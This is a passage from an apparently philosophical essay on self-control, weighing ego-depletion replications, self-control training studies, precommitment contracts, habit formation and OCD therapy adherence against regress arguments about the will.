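Ainslie models the will on how nations avoid nuclear war without a world government. He calls the result "a will without an organ, serving a self without a seat". Each nation keeps the peace because breaking it would do that nation too much harm, and none of them has to regard the arrangement as legitimate. Korsgaard, by contrast, wants Ruth to identify with her constitution and to accept reason's decision because deciding is reason's role. On Ainslie's view, Ruth keeps her rule only when the larger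 rewards motivate her more strongly than the smaller one. Korsgaard would say that this only refines the Combat Model's calculation of which force wins, and that Ruth is still a bystander to the contest.

The second charge is not quite fair. Unlike a bystander's predictions, Ruth's affect the result. What she expects to do later affects what she does now, which in turn changes what she can expect. Ainslie thinks this is why people cannot be certain of their choices in advance and why they feel they take part in making them. In *The Subjective Experience of Intertemporal Bargaining*, a chapter of his book, he admits that people experience themselves as basically unitary and have paid remarkably little attention to bundling. His theory can accommodate this, since people who follow a rule for long enough stop noticing that they ever bargained over it.

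The first charge is harder to answer. Suppose Ruth's interests settle on a different truce, in which she smokes only on Saturdays, and she keeps to it for years. Ainslie can criticise this rule because his basic test of a rational choice is whether it serves the person's longest-range interest, and giving up altogether would probably serve that interest better. But in his marketplace the longest-range interest is one competitor among others. It often has the largest total behind it when Ruth counts her choices together, which explains how it can win. Korsgaard would still ask why it should have the right to decide on the Saturdays when it loses.

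## Is willpower a limited resource?

Ainslie and Sripada disagree about where Ruth gets the power to refuse a cigarette. For Ainslie it comes from the rewards she expects, and for Sripada from a process that blocks the craving and has a strength of its own. If Sripada is right, her control could weaken while her desires stayed the same. Psychologists have been looking for such a change since the 1990s. They call it ego depletion, a claimed drop in self-control after a person has already exerted it. The original theory was that exerting self-control uses up a limited resource.

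If self-control draws on a limited supply of willpower, the governing part has a power that is not just another desire. The strength regress could then stop, because food and sleep might refill the supply without any earlier act of self-control. If there is no such supply, Ruth needs a motive that can control her desires by itself. The regress is then harder to stop, though Mele's small actions and Ainslie's bundled choices would still offer ways to stop it.

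### Radishes and chocolate

The social psychologist Roy Baumeister got the idea that willpower is a limited resource from reading other people's research. In *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, he recalls that navy personnel could not watch their sonar screens attentively for ever, even when a missed submarine might have killed them. People who tried to diet and stop smoking at the same time did badly at both.

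In 1998 Baumeister and his colleagues published the experiment that became the standard example. Participants entered a room that smelled of baking chocolate and found chocolate chip cookies and a bowl of radishes. The experimenters told one group to eat only radishes and another to eat only cookies, then left each person alone and watched through a one-way mirror. A control group skipped the food. Sims (2013), in *Willpower and Ego-Depletion*, reports that everyone obeyed, though some of the radish eaters looked longingly at the cookies or picked one up to smell it.

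All three groups then worked on a geometrical puzzle that, unknown to them, had no solution. The experimenters timed how long each person kept trying. According to lecture slides by Baumeister, the radish group gave up after 8.35 minutes on average, the cookie group after about 19, and the control group after about 21. Eating cookies does not seem to have helped the cookie group persist, since it lasted about as long as the control group, but resisting them seems to have made it harder for the radish group to persist.

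The radish eaters might simply have resented missing the cookies, so Sims turns to experiments in which the first task denied nobody a treat. People who hid their reactions to a disturbing film let go of a handgrip sooner than people who watched it naturally. People who had made a long series of choices between products kept an arm in nearly freezing water for just under half a minute, compared with just over a minute for a comparison group. Bad mood does not seem to explain the results either, because suppressing laughter at a funny film impaired later work on anagrams just as suppressing distress did.

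In another experiment, hiding emotions made people worse at hard reasoning problems but not at questions of vocabulary and general knowledge. Sims concludes that all deliberate, effortful thinking draws on the resource, not just resisting temptation.

### The muscle and its fuel

Baumeister, Vohs and Tice (2007), in *The Strength Model of Self-Control*, compared self-control to a muscle that tires temporarily with use, so that exerting it on one task weakens it for unrelated tasks too. The comparison also suggests that weeks of training can strengthen self-control, which is a separate claim. They named blood glucose, the sugar the blood carries to the brain, as an important part of the energy self-control uses.

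The evidence for glucose came mainly from Matthew Gailliot and colleagues. Their participants watched a silent film of a woman talking while words appeared on the screen. Blood glucose fell in those who had to ignore the words, but not in those who watched freely. In a further experiment, everyone drank lemonade after the film and then took the Stroop test, which requires people to name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. Ignoring the words led to worse results among people whose lemonade contained an artificial sweetener, but not among those whose lemonade contained sugar.

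Later results do not fit the glucose explanation well, although it would conveniently end the strength regress, since Ruth could restore her resolve with a sugary drink. Daniel Molden and colleagues reported in 2012 that people performed better after merely rinsing their mouths with a sugar solution, which did not raise their blood glucose. *Exercising self-control increases responsivity to hedonic and eudaimonic rewards* reports that meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, have also cast doubt on the role of glucose.

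Incentives were an even greater difficulty for the theory that willpower depends on sugar, because they improved performance without supplying any. In 2003 Mark Muraven and Elisaveta Slessareva told some participants that their performance on the second task would help to develop treatments for Alzheimer's disease, and in another experiment they offered larger payments. With enough incentive, people who had already exerted themselves did about as well as those who had not.

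Baumeister and Vohs (2016) gave up the early idea that a depleted brain has run out of fuel. In their revised theory, people save the energy they have left. Baumeister points out that tired muscles behave the same way, because someone who is paid enough can still pull as hard as before but is even more tired afterwards.

The revision is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test. If performance falls, people are saving energy, and if it does not, they may have drawn on their reserves. The theory still predicts that anyone who draws on reserves will do worse on a third task. The revision also gives motivation a larger role, because a person who gives up still has energy left, and what she wants helps determine whether she uses it.

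### What large tests found

Psychologists measure effects like this one by d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. In 2010 Martin Hagger and colleagues pooled 198 comparisons and found a d of 0.62, which psychologists consider medium-sized.

Evan Carter and Michael McCullough suspected that this average was too high because journals prefer positive results. The results of small studies vary widely, so if only the positive ones are published, small published studies will show larger effects than big ones. Carter and McCullough used a method that fits a line to this pattern and extends it to an imaginary study with no sampling error. The correction eliminated the effect and turned it slightly negative, according to *Cognitive Reserve?*, a review that compares the dispute to one about the mental benefits of bilingualism.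 Since most of the original studies were small, the line had to extend well beyond the data. The correction is therefore better evidence that the published average was inflated than that the true effect is zero.

To avoid this problem, Hagger organised a replication in about two dozen laboratories. They all followed the same procedure and preregistered it, committing in advance to their methods and analyses. The Association for Psychological Science's *Replication Project Investigates Self-Control as Limited Resource* reported in 2016 that the laboratories had tested more than 2,100 participants and had not reproduced the original finding. The effect was d = 0.04, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15.

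Participants in the depletion group pressed a key when a word contained the letter "e", unless another vowel stood close to it. Baumeister had suggested several older procedures, but the organisers wanted a computer task that would work in any language and culture. In a statement quoted in Discover's *The End of Ego-Depletion Theory?*, he and Kathleen Vohs said they had passed along a task from a 2014 study by Sripada and colleagues because nothing else met the requirements. Discover replied that Baumeister and Vohs would probably not have questioned the task if the results had been positive. Even if that is true, it does not show that the task was tiring enough. Baumeister says Junhua Dang reanalysed the data and found that the task had mostly failed to deplete people, and that the few signs of depletion agreed with the theory.

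Dang and colleagues published their own replication in 2021. They used the Stroop test as the tiring task, with 1,775 participants in 12 laboratories, and found a statistically significant effect of d = 0.10. The effect rose to 0.16 when they left out people who might have been answering at random. Baumeister calls this replication a clear success, though the full-sample effect was about a sixth the size of the 2010 average.

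Vohs led the largest test, which she and Baumeister had promised after the 2016 result, and reported it with her colleagues in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2021). With 3,531 participants in 36 laboratories, they found a nonsignificant effect of d = 0.06. The data were four times as likely if there was no effect as if there was an effect of around 0.30.

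Baumeister objects that this result was mixed, and that an editor told the researchers to feature the negative analysis and bury the positive one in a supplementary file. But their abstract reports both analyses. The positive one included participants whom the preregistered plan excluded, and it found an effect of only d = 0.08, with the data about equally likely under either hypothesis. The researchers had good reason to put the planned analysis first, and the positive one hardly supports a strong resource theory.

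### Longer and harder tasks

Defenders of the theory now emphasise that most participants had worked only briefly. *Self-control and limited willpower* (2024), a review by Baumeister and colleagues, recommends longer and stronger first tasks. It also claims that the effect's replicability has been well established, which is generous given that three large tests found effects of 0.04, 0.10 and 0.06.

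*Revisiting Ego Depletion* (Dang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) provided better evidence a year later. Participants spent 30 to 40 minutes on an antisaccade task, which requires looking away from a sudden flash instead of towards it. They then did a Go/No-go task, which requires responding quickly to some signals and holding back at others. In 14 samples with 2,078 participants, the effect size was between 0.31 and 0.35, and it hardly varied between samples.

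The last column of the table shows each effect as the chance that a randomly chosen depleted person does worse than a randomly chosen rested one, assuming that scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread. With no effect, the chance would be 50 per cent.

| Test | Size | Effect (d) | Chance that the depleted person does worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hagger's meta-analysis, 2010 | 198 comparisons | 0.62 | 67% |
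| Hagger's replication, 2016 | Over 2,100 people | 0.04 | 51% |
| Dang's replication, 2021 | 1,775 people | 0.10 | 53% |
| Vohs, 2021 | 3,531 people | 0.06 | 52% |
| Dang and colleagues, 2025 | 2,078 people | 0.31 to 0.35 | 59% to 60% |

The psychologist Michael Inzlicht published brain recordings in support of ego depletion in 2007 and later became one of its leading critics. In *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue*, he calls the new result about as convincing as results in psychology get. But he thinks Dang's team found ordinary mental fatigue, which researchers have studied for over a century. The original theory was about a special resource that a few minutes of resisting cookies could use up. In his view, the new study does not validate most of the thousand or so studies that used such brief tasks, and researchers would have to repeat each one with a better method. He estimates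 an experiment with Dang's procedure needs about 320 participants. By the same sort of calculation, an effect of 0.06 would require about 8,700.

Baumeister considers the question settled. He argues that if the hundreds of positive findings were luck, there should be just as many studies in which depleted people did better, and there are almost none. This would be a good argument if journals published every result. If they mostly publish results that fit a popular theory, the opposite results will go unpublished whether or not the theory is true. Ego depletion was so popular that, according to Vohs and her co-authors (2018), a new article relying on it came out almost every day.

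Baumeister also says that experimenters who fail to find the effect have nearly always failed to make people tired. In the 2021 test by Vohs's group, the effect seemed larger among participants who reported more fatigue. But people who find one task exhausting may be bored, unwell or uninterested in the experiment, any of which would make them do worse on the next task.

If control uses up a resource, depletion should also grow the longer someone works. *Ego Does Not Deplete over Time* reports an online experiment that tested this prediction and did not support it. That result is hard to reconcile with the success of Dang's long task, unless fatigue appears only after people have worked hard without much relief.

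Outside the laboratory, medical workers wash their hands less often towards the end of a long shift, and doctors prescribe more unnecessary antibiotics late in the day. Baumeister and Inzlicht both cite these findings, but to support opposing views. A tired doctor may have less self-control left, or may care more about getting home than about arguing with a patient.

### Less able or less willing?

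Inzlicht and Brandon Schmeichel proposed in 2012 that exerting self-control for a while changes what people want. They become less interested in restraining their desires and more interested in satisfying them. They also pay more attention to signs of reward and less to reminders to control themselves. On this view, Owen eats the cookie after a hard day because his priorities have shifted, although he could still refuse it.

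*Exercising self-control increases responsivity to hedonic and eudaimonic rewards* supports part of this, since people in that research responded more strongly to rewards after exerting self-control. This was true of meaningful rewards as well as pleasant ones, so a tired person need not care only about pleasure.

The incentive experiments fit this account easily, but they do not rule out a limited resource. A tired person might perform well because the money restores her interest, or because it leads her to work harder to make up for a reduced capacity. *Self-Control Following Prior Exertion* (Mlynski, Roth and colleagues, 2025) explains that researchers can separate the two accounts only by measuring effort as well as performance. If tired people have merely lost interest, offering them a payment should raise their effort to that of rested people offered the same amount. If they have lost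 capacity, they should have to exert more effort than the rested people to do equally well.

An earlier brain-imaging study had suggested that tired people lose some of their capacity for self-control. Tired people who could earn a reward did as well on the Stroop test as rested people, but showed more activity in a brain region linked to the task. Mlynski and colleagues note that this activity is not a direct measure of effort. They instead measured systolic blood pressure, which rises as the heart contracts more forcefully. Half of their 172 participants did a series of difficult tasks, while the rest watched videos and did an easy task. Everyone then took the Stroop test, either for no extra money or for a chance to earn up to €4.

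Neither account predicted the results. The difficult tasks tired people, according to their own reports and their blood pressure, but all four groups performed about equally well on the Stroop test. Effort during the test depended only on the money. The experimenters had created fatigue without its usual consequence, a kind of failure that Baumeister calls rare. But with only about 43 people in each group, the experimenters could easily have missed an effect as small as the one Dang's team found in 2025.

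Sims cites a different experiment to argue that tired people lose capacity. In 2012 Vohs, Baumeister and Schmeichel gave participants no tiring tasks, one or four, and told some of them that good results would benefit consumers' welfare, happiness and health. This appeal cancelled the effect of one task but not of four. Participants reported about the same motivation regardless of how many tasks they had done. If motivation were the whole explanation, Sims argues, enough extra motivation should always help. But helping consumers may not have been enough motivation after four tasks, whereas Muraven and Slessareva had offered money. A better test would be to increase the payment until performance either recovered or stopped improving.

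### The cost of doing something else

Amaya (2020), in *The Science of Self-Control*, asks why people find self-control effortful and unpleasant if it serves their own goals. Robert Kurzban and colleagues had proposed an explanation in 2013. People can use their capacity for deliberate thought on only a few things at once, so using it for one purpose means giving up another. The value of the best alternative given up is called the opportunity cost. In Kurzban's account, the feeling of effort is an estimate of that cost, and it leads people to stop when something else seems more worthwhile.

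Suppose Owen is doing his tax return. On the resource theory, his attention will fail once he has used up enough energy or wants to save the rest. On Kurzban's account, whether it fails depends on what else he could be doing. If his phone is on the desk, the tax return should feel harder than if the phone is in another room, although the sums are the same. If he switches to an equally difficult chess problem that he likes better, his attention should recover immediately, without food or rest.

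Kurzban's account explains why half an hour of looking away from flashes is so tedious, since almost anything else would be more rewarding. It is less able to explain effects that carry over to a new task, because a rested person and a tired one have the same alternatives when the new task begins. Kurzban could reply that after half an hour of helping an experimenter, people think they have done enough and see less value in helping further. This reply is plausible, but it makes his account look very similar to Inzlicht and Schmeichel's.

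### Believing that willpower runs out

Perhaps people tire because they expect to. Veronika Job, Carol Dweck and Gregory Walton tested this in 2010 by using slanted questionnaires to lead some participants to think of willpower as limited and others to think of it as unlimited. A demanding first task made those who thought of it as limited do worse on the second task, as in earlier studies. Those who thought of it as unlimited did slightly better after the demanding task.

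A simple resource theory cannot explain this, because answering a questionnaire does not restore a depleted resource. But someone might be able to ignore mild tiredness and not severe tiredness. The 2012 experiment with up to four tasks supports this. Believing in unlimited willpower protected people after one task, which agrees with Job's result. After four tasks, however, the believers also did significantly worse at reasoning and at waiting for a reward.

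Later research has had mixed results. Several follow-up studies also found no depletion among people who think willpower is unlimited, and linked that belief to better study habits and more emotional support for a partner. But in the much larger test by Vohs and her colleagues, people's beliefs about willpower made no difference to the size of the effect. This is a more serious problem for Job's account than the small overall effect, because an average near zero could conceal a loss among people who believe in limits and a gain among people who do not. The analysis of beliefs was exploratory, though, and does not show what would happen if someone deliberately changed them.

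The correlations with study habits and relationships are weak evidence that the belief improves either one. Students who have always found it easy to work may conclude that willpower is unlimited, so their success could produce the belief.

### Does depletion refute the Law of Desire?

Sims argues that ego depletion shows that people can at least try to resist what they most want. He attacks a version of the Law of Desire on which people try to do something only if their desire to do it is stronger than any conflicting desire. His argument has six steps:

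1. If this principle is true, nobody intentionally resists a desire while it is strongest. Such resistance can only come from thoughts that occur to a person without her trying to have them, as Kennett and Smith proposed.
2. Thoughts of that kind take no effort.
3. Depletion impairs effortful mental work and leaves effortless processes alone.
4. So depletion should not affect people's resistance to their strongest desire.
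5. But it does affect it.
6. So the principle is false.

For step 5, Sims cites a 2000 experiment by Vohs and Todd Heatherton. Women who were chronic dieters watched a film, and some had to hide their feelings. An experimenter then asked them to rate three flavours of ice cream and let them eat as much as they wanted. Those who had hidden their feelings ate significantly more. Sims reasons that a woman who is still scooping ice cream must want to continue more than she wants to stop, so if she is also trying to stop, she is trying to resist her strongest desire.

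Sims recognises that after two scoops she might still want to stop more than she wants a third, and might try to keep it that way as her appetite grows. She would then be acting in advance of the temptation, which the principle allows. Sims answers that other cases cannot fit this description, such as a man lying in bed and struggling to get up. But this example is not an experiment on depletion, so the argument now rests on how hard it feels to get up.

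Mele would reject step 1, because he thinks a dieter could intentionally picture the ice cream as fat even while she most wanted to eat it. Depletion could make the picture less vivid or effective, and she would eat more without ever having tried to do something she did not most want to do.

Hiding their feelings may also have left the dieters less interested in dieting, and the experiment with four tiring tasks does not rule this out.

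Recent evidence makes step 5 harder to defend. The dieters' first task was brief, and large studies have found that brief tasks have little or no effect. The longer procedure of Dang and colleagues has a reliable effect, but on a task that involves withholding a response to a signal. Hardly anyone wants to give the wrong response in such a task, so mistakes are slips rather than failures to resist desire. To revive his argument, Sims would need an experiment that tires people thoroughly and then tempts them with something they badly want. He would also need an independent measure of desire, which the debate about the Law of Desire still lacks.

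### Fuel, motives and the regress

If future experiments confirm a separate resource, that would help against the strength regress, because Ruth's power to refuse a cigarette at ten o'clock could come from a good night's sleep. She would still need a motive to use that power, especially if people tend to save it, but the motive could be weaker than her craving, as in Sripada's forklift example.

Even if willpower were a limited resource, the authority regress would remain, because the resource would not determine what a person should use it for. The students who ate radishes were following an experimenter's instructions, and nobody supposes that avoiding cookies expressed their deepest values. Owen could use the same energy to keep going in an eating contest he thinks is stupid.

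The origin regress would still apply if willpower were a measurable resource, because nobody chooses how much energy they begin with. One of Paul Edwards's two compulsives had the energy for therapy and the other did not, and a measurable resource would make that description more literal. Sims thinks depletion also makes people less responsible for giving in, because it makes self-control harder. That could partly excuse a tired person, but Strawson's argument applies to rested people too.

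Suppose instead that tiredness only changes people's motives. Sripada would lose a promising source of evidence for a separate power of control, though his theory could still be true, because a power to block desires need not weaken with use. The strength regress would still not follow. In the experiment by Mlynski and colleagues, a chance to earn €4 was enough to increase people's effort, so an ordinary desire for money supplied the motive.

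This possibility makes the question of authority harder. If Ruth's priorities really change every evening, it is not obvious why her morning priorities should count as hers and the evening ones as a lapse. Bratman could point out that her policy of refusing cigarettes continues through both. Inzlicht's theory describes how her motives change but gives no reason to prefer the policy.

If beliefs about willpower do matter, Ruth's control would depend partly on her confidence, as it does on Ainslie's account. That confidence would again need a source. The participants in Job's experiment got theirs from a questionnaire that somebody else had written.

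## Can weak self-control build stronger self-control?

Paul Edwards's patient A had the energy and courage for a demanding therapy, and patient B did not. Neither man made his own starting point, but B may not have to stay at his. He might become strong enough for the therapy by doing something easier first. Since the 1990s, psychologists have been testing whether people can build self-control this way.

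### A model of building strength

The numbers in this model are invented and serve only as an illustration. Let a person's strength, S, be a measure of how demanding a task he can get himself to do. It fades by 10 per cent at each step, which might be a week, and a successful effort adds something back. His strength at the next step is then

S′ = 0.9S + g

where g is what the effort adds, or zero if he makes none.

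Therapy requires a strength of at least 4 and adds 0.8 per step. A starts at 5. After one step he has lost 10% of his strength and gained 0.8, which leaves him at 0.9 × 5 + 0.8 = 5.3. He keeps rising towards 8, by less each step, because at 8 his loss would equal his gain. B starts at 3, cannot begin the therapy, and declines. Now suppose someone offers B easier exercises, which require a strength of only 2 and add 0.5 per step.

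| Step | A in therapy | B without exercises | B with exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 5.30 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| 4 | 6.03 | 1.97 | 3.69 |
| 7 | 6.57 | 1.43 | 4.04 |

After seven steps B passes 4 and can start therapy, and he then climbs towards 8 as A does. Each effort, including the first, takes only strength he already has, so the strength regress has a stopping point.

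B still needs two things that the exercises cannot give him. First, his strength has to be above the lowest step when he starts. If he hears about the exercises four steps late, his strength will have fallen to 1.97, and he will be unable to do even those. Second, he has to want to climb, since the model describes only his ability to do so, not his motivation. Both come from outside his own training, as the origin regress would lead us to expect.

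Other people can reduce the self-control that a step requires. Suppose a therapist's encouragement lowers the strength the therapy requires from 4 to 2.5. B can then begin at once, and his strength rises from 3 to 3.5, then 3.95, then 4.36. After these three steps his strength exceeds 4, so he can continue without the encouragement.

This depends on how much the exercises add. If they added only 0.3, B would gain exactly what he lost and stay at 3 however long he practised. And if the exercises only make B better at the exercises themselves, he will be no more ready for therapy than before.

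### Does practice carry over to other tasks?

The strength model, which compares self-control to a muscle, predicts that practice at overriding any impulse will improve self-control in general. Muraven, Baumeister and Tice (1999) ran the first training study, in *Longitudinal improvement of self-regulation through practice*. For two weeks, 69 American college students worked on their posture, regulated their moods, recorded what they ate or, in a comparison group, did no exercises. The researchers then tested them with a handgrip after asking them to suppress a thought, and reported that the students who had done exercises had improved. However, Miles, Sheeran and colleagues (2016), in *Does Self-Control Improve With Practice?*, point out that the students who tried to improve their mood performed worse than the control groups.

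A later study, *Building Self-Control Strength* (Muraven, 2010), tested 92 adults before and after two weeks of practice. It used a stop-signal test, in which people have to hold back a response at short notice. Those who cut back on sweets or squeezed a handgrip improved more than those who practised tasks that required no self-control. This design was better because the comparison group also had a task they believed should help. According to Miles and colleagues, another of Muraven's studies found that avoiding sweets for two weeks seemed to help people avoid cigarettes, which would be good news for Ruth.

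Jarrett (2016) reports in *Practising self-control with a squeezy handgrip boosted these students' grades* that students in Switzerland who squeezed a handgrip twice a day for two weeks got considerably higher grades seven months later. This is the most surprising result because training usually has narrower effects. People who train their working memory, for example, get better at similar memory tasks but rarely at anything else.

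*Does self-control training improve self-control?* (Friese, Frankenbach and colleagues, 2017) combined 33 studies, ten of them unpublished, with 2,616 participants, most of them students. All 33 assigned people to groups at random and tested them on something other than what they had practised. The average effect was g = 0.30 (g is nearly the same measure as d). With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen trained person would do better than a randomly chosen untrained one about 58 per cent of the time. An earlier meta-analysis had found an average of 1.07, but it covered only nine studies, and three of those had unclear methods and exceptionally large effects, the largest above 8.

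The average conceals some large differences:

| Comparison | Larger effect | Smaller effect |
|---|---|---|
| Published or unpublished | Published: 0.37 | Unpublished: 0.13 |
| Who did the research | Baumeister and known collaborators: 0.51 | Others: 0.22 |
| What the control group did | Nothing: 0.43 | Another task: 0.23 |
| State of participants when tested | After an effortful task: 0.60 | Without one: 0.21 |
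| Time of the test | Soon after training: 0.31 | Later: 0.18 |

Only the differences in the second and fourth rows are statistically significant. Still, we would expect the first three if journals preferred positive results and participants tried harder when they knew what the experimenters hoped for. Friese and colleagues corrected for missing negative results in two ways. One reduced the average to 0.24 and the other to 0.13, which is not reliably different from zero.

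The fourth row gives the strength model the most support, because it suggests that training gives people stamina. But large tests of ego depletion have found that brief tasks hardly weaken self-control, so it is unclear what the training would protect people from.

Miles and colleagues tried to avoid these problems. They recruited students at a British university for what they called "brain training", without mentioning self-control, and 174 of them finished the six-week programme. One group used their non-dominant hand for everyday activities. Another practised the Stroop test and the stop-signal test online. Of the two control groups, one solved mathematical and verbal problems, and the other only filled in a weekly questionnaire. The students in the first three groups completed an average of about 29 of their 30 sessions, so a lack of practice is very unlikely to explain any failure to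 benefit.

The researchers then tested the students for improvement in several ways. They measured how long the students could hold a handgrip before and after four demanding tasks, and how much chocolate they ate when they thought they were taking part in consumer research. They also asked about 27 everyday behaviours, from studying to gossiping, and had the students keep a diary for a week. Training made no difference to any of these measures, and it did not weaken the influence of existing habits. But the students who had used their non-dominant hand believed that their self-control had improved, so a study that relied on self-reports might have found that the training worked.

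Miles and colleagues calculated that their results on the demanding tasks were more than four times as likely if training had no effect as under a hypothesis based on the earlier average of 1.07. They could not rule out an effect of 0.17, which would take 429 people per group to detect reliably. Such a weak effect might still help B if it accumulated, but then six weeks of practice should have a larger effect than two weeks, and there is no sign that it does. The gains may also fade too quickly to build on. Miles and colleagues cite an experiment in which a week of logical reasoning exercises influenced ego depletion immediately afterwards but not a week later.

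Miles and colleagues found that students who started with less self-control did not benefit more than the others. But none of their students started with as little self-control as B, and Friese and colleagues included only mentally healthy adults, so we can learn little from these studies about people whose lack of self-control is a serious problem.

Lee and Kemmelmeier (2017), in *How reliable are the effects of self-control training?*, also asked people to use their non-dominant hand for two weeks, and found no improvement on a physical test, the Stroop test or a questionnaire. The people who followed the instructions were mainly those who already thought self-control could change. So wanting to get better may not be enough to make B practise if he thinks practice is useless.

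Newer work has not settled the question. In *Just do it*, De Ridder, van der Weiden and colleagues (2020) used an electronic diary to follow a varied group of people through four months of daily practice, a more realistic period than two weeks, and concluded that practice improves self-control. But regular practice can be a sign of growing self-control as well as a cause of it, and a diary does not easily separate the two. *Training Willpower*, a 2022 review, reports four meta-analyses of self-control training in young adults, but together they cover only 33 studies, so their agreement is weaker support than four independent findings would be.

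The exercises used in these experiments may be the wrong ones. *Unbreakable Resolutions as an Effective Tactic for Self-Control* (2021) objects that participants practise doing what an experimenter tells them, when they should practise doing what they have told themselves to do, using small tasks of their own choice. It cites Barrett, an earlier writer on the will, who recommended deliberately useless exercises such as standing on a chair for five minutes. The idea fits Ainslie's view that people keep personal rules partly because they trust themselves to keep them, but it still needs to be tested.

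Friese and colleagues suggest a different explanation: the usual training has people override impulses without teaching them how. Preschool children can learn to make a treat less tempting by thinking about features that have nothing to do with eating it, much as Owen pictured his cookie as a lump of fat. A meta-analysis of programmes that teach such skills to children and adolescents found an effect of 0.32 on self-control and 0.27 on delinquency. These effects are close to the average of 0.30 for the usual training, but delinquency is a more important outcome than performance on a laboratory test. If people are learning skills, B's strength may hardly change, but his task becomes easier.

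### Ways of needing less strength

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He blocks his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast, with orders to tie him tighter if he asks to be released. When he hears the song he does ask, and they tie him tighter. The plan works even if Ulysses cannot resist the song, as long as he makes his arrangements before he hears it and has a crew to carry them out.

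This is precommitment, in which a person acts in advance to rule out or penalize a later choice. Economists have tested a modern version, the commitment contract. *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) describes a study that offered smokers in the Philippines a special savings account. Those who accepted deposited money for six months and then took a urine test. If they failed, the money went to charity. Only 11 per cent accepted, but smokers offered the account were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who were not. If the offer helped only those who accepted it, it must have raised their chance of passing by roughly 27 points. The difference between the two groups remained in a surprise test at twelve months.

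Halpern and colleagues compared contracts of this kind with simple rewards in *Randomized Trial of Four Financial-Incentive Programs for Smoking Cessation* (2015). They offered some of their 2,538 American participants about $800 for quitting. Others could get a similar sum if they first deposited about $150 of their own, which they would lose if they smoked. Of those offered each scheme, 90 per cent accepted the reward and 14 per cent accepted the deposit. Six months later, 15.7 per cent of those offered the reward had stopped smoking, compared with 10.2 per cent of those offered the deposit and 6 per cent of those who got the usual help. But among people who would have accepted either scheme, the estimated quit rate was 13 percentage points higher with the deposit.

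Precommitment can be very effective for people who choose it, but most people don't. Signing a contract takes less resolve than refusing cigarettes for six months, but it still takes some, along with enough confidence to risk the money. Someone like B, who expects to fail, has good reason to keep his $150. The plain reward would be an easier first step for him, but somebody else has to pay for it.

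People can also stay away from temptation, which is easier than binding themselves. In a 2012 study by Wilhelm Hofmann and others, cited by Miles and colleagues, people with high self-control reported resisting fewer temptations in daily life. A 2014 study found that people with more self-control less often made active efforts to control themselves. If self-control grew mainly through use, as a muscle does, we would expect people who seldom use it to have little of it.

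These correlations may exist because people with high self-control arrange their lives well, or simply because they have milder cravings, in which case their example is no use to Ruth. Experiments are more helpful. In *A Stitch in Time* (2016), Duckworth and colleagues asked some students to remove temptations from their surroundings while they pursued a study goal. These students were more likely to meet their goals than students who tried to resist temptation directly or who got no advice. Nearly everyone can move a phone to another room. Ruth can do something similar by avoiding the smokers at a party, but B's compulsion is with him wherever he goes, and avoiding whatever sets it off may be part of his illness.

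Habit can lower the step too, because people need less control to do something they do automatically. In *How Are Habits Formed* (2010), Lally and colleagues followed 96 volunteers who each chose something to do every day in the same situation, such as drinking water with lunch. Among those whose progress the researchers could model well, the behaviour took a median of 66 days to become almost as automatic as it would get, with estimates from 18 to 254 days. Missing a single day did little harm. In the model, an action that needs a strength of 4 in the first week might need only 2 by the tenth, so a person could keep it up without becoming stronger. Bad habits form the same way, and B's compulsions have had years to become automatic.

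### What happens when people are offered therapy for compulsions

In Paul Edwards's example, treatment requires unusual energy and courage, and people who lack them cannot begin. We now have evidence about these assumptions from obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). People with OCD have persistent unwanted thoughts that make them anxious, and perform rituals to relieve the anxiety. Hospers's man who washed his hands constantly for fear of germs might well be diagnosed with OCD today.

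British and American guidelines recommend exposure and response prevention, or ERP. Patients face what makes them anxious and refrain from the ritual, for example by touching a door handle and then not washing. Many clinicians combine ERP with cognitive therapy, which helps patients reconsider the beliefs behind their fear. Both are forms of cognitive behavioural therapy, or CBT.

Leeuwerik, Cavanagh and Strauss combined the results of 123 studies in *Patient Adherence to Cognitive Behavioural Therapy for Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*. They found that 15.6 per cent of eligible patients refused CBT, and that 15.9 per cent of those who started dropped out. So out of every hundred people offered treatment, about 84 begin and 71 finish. They calculated the refusal rate only from studies without a control group, to reduce the chance of counting people who had refused something else, such as a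 drug or a place on a waiting list.

ERP on its own has a reputation for driving patients away. Ong, Clyde and colleagues (2016) note in *Dropout rates in exposure with response prevention for obsessive-compulsive disorder* that writers often say a quarter of patients refuse it or drop out, but that most of these estimates come from only one or two studies. In 21 randomised trials with 1,400 participants, they found that 14.7 per cent dropped out of ERP, which was not significantly different from the rate for other treatments. Only two trials reported separate refusal rates for ERP, which averaged 4 per cent. That figure is probably too low for patients in general, because people who join a trial have already agreed to the possibility of ERP.

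Fear also seems to be a less common reason for refusing than Edwards's example suggests. In a study that Leeuwerik and colleagues cite, 55 per cent of those who refused CBT did so mainly because of practical barriers such as cost and inconvenience. Only 20 per cent refused mainly because they were too anxious or afraid, and 12 per cent of those who dropped out did so mainly for that reason. If the same proportions held everywhere, about three in every hundred people offered treatment would turn it down out of fear. However, patients may cite cost rather than admit that they are frightened, and people too frightened to see a doctor, as B may well be, never appear in these studies.

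The treatment works well for many patients. *Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy for Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, a meta-analysis of 16 randomised trials with 756 participants, found an effect size of 1.39 at the end of treatment. With an effect that large, a treated patient would be better off than an untreated one about 84 per cent of the time. By follow-up the effect size had fallen to 0.43. Many patients still have the disorder when treatment ends. Leeuwerik and colleagues cite remission rates of between 42 and 52 per cent, although studies use different symptom thresholds for remission.

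The therapy's effect of 1.39 is several times the size of any that handgrip or posture exercises have reliably produced. The comparison is not quite fair, because the therapy works directly on the compulsion, whereas training studies measure improvement in something the person has not practised. But it suggests that B would do better to practise on his own compulsion than on unrelated tasks.

Ong and colleagues describe the exposure in ERP as gradual, so the treatment already includes the easier steps that had to be added to the model. B might start by waiting a minute to wash after touching his own front door, and get to public toilets weeks later. As his fear subsides, each situation also demands less of him than it would have at the start. He may finish the therapy without ever having as much courage as A had when starting it.

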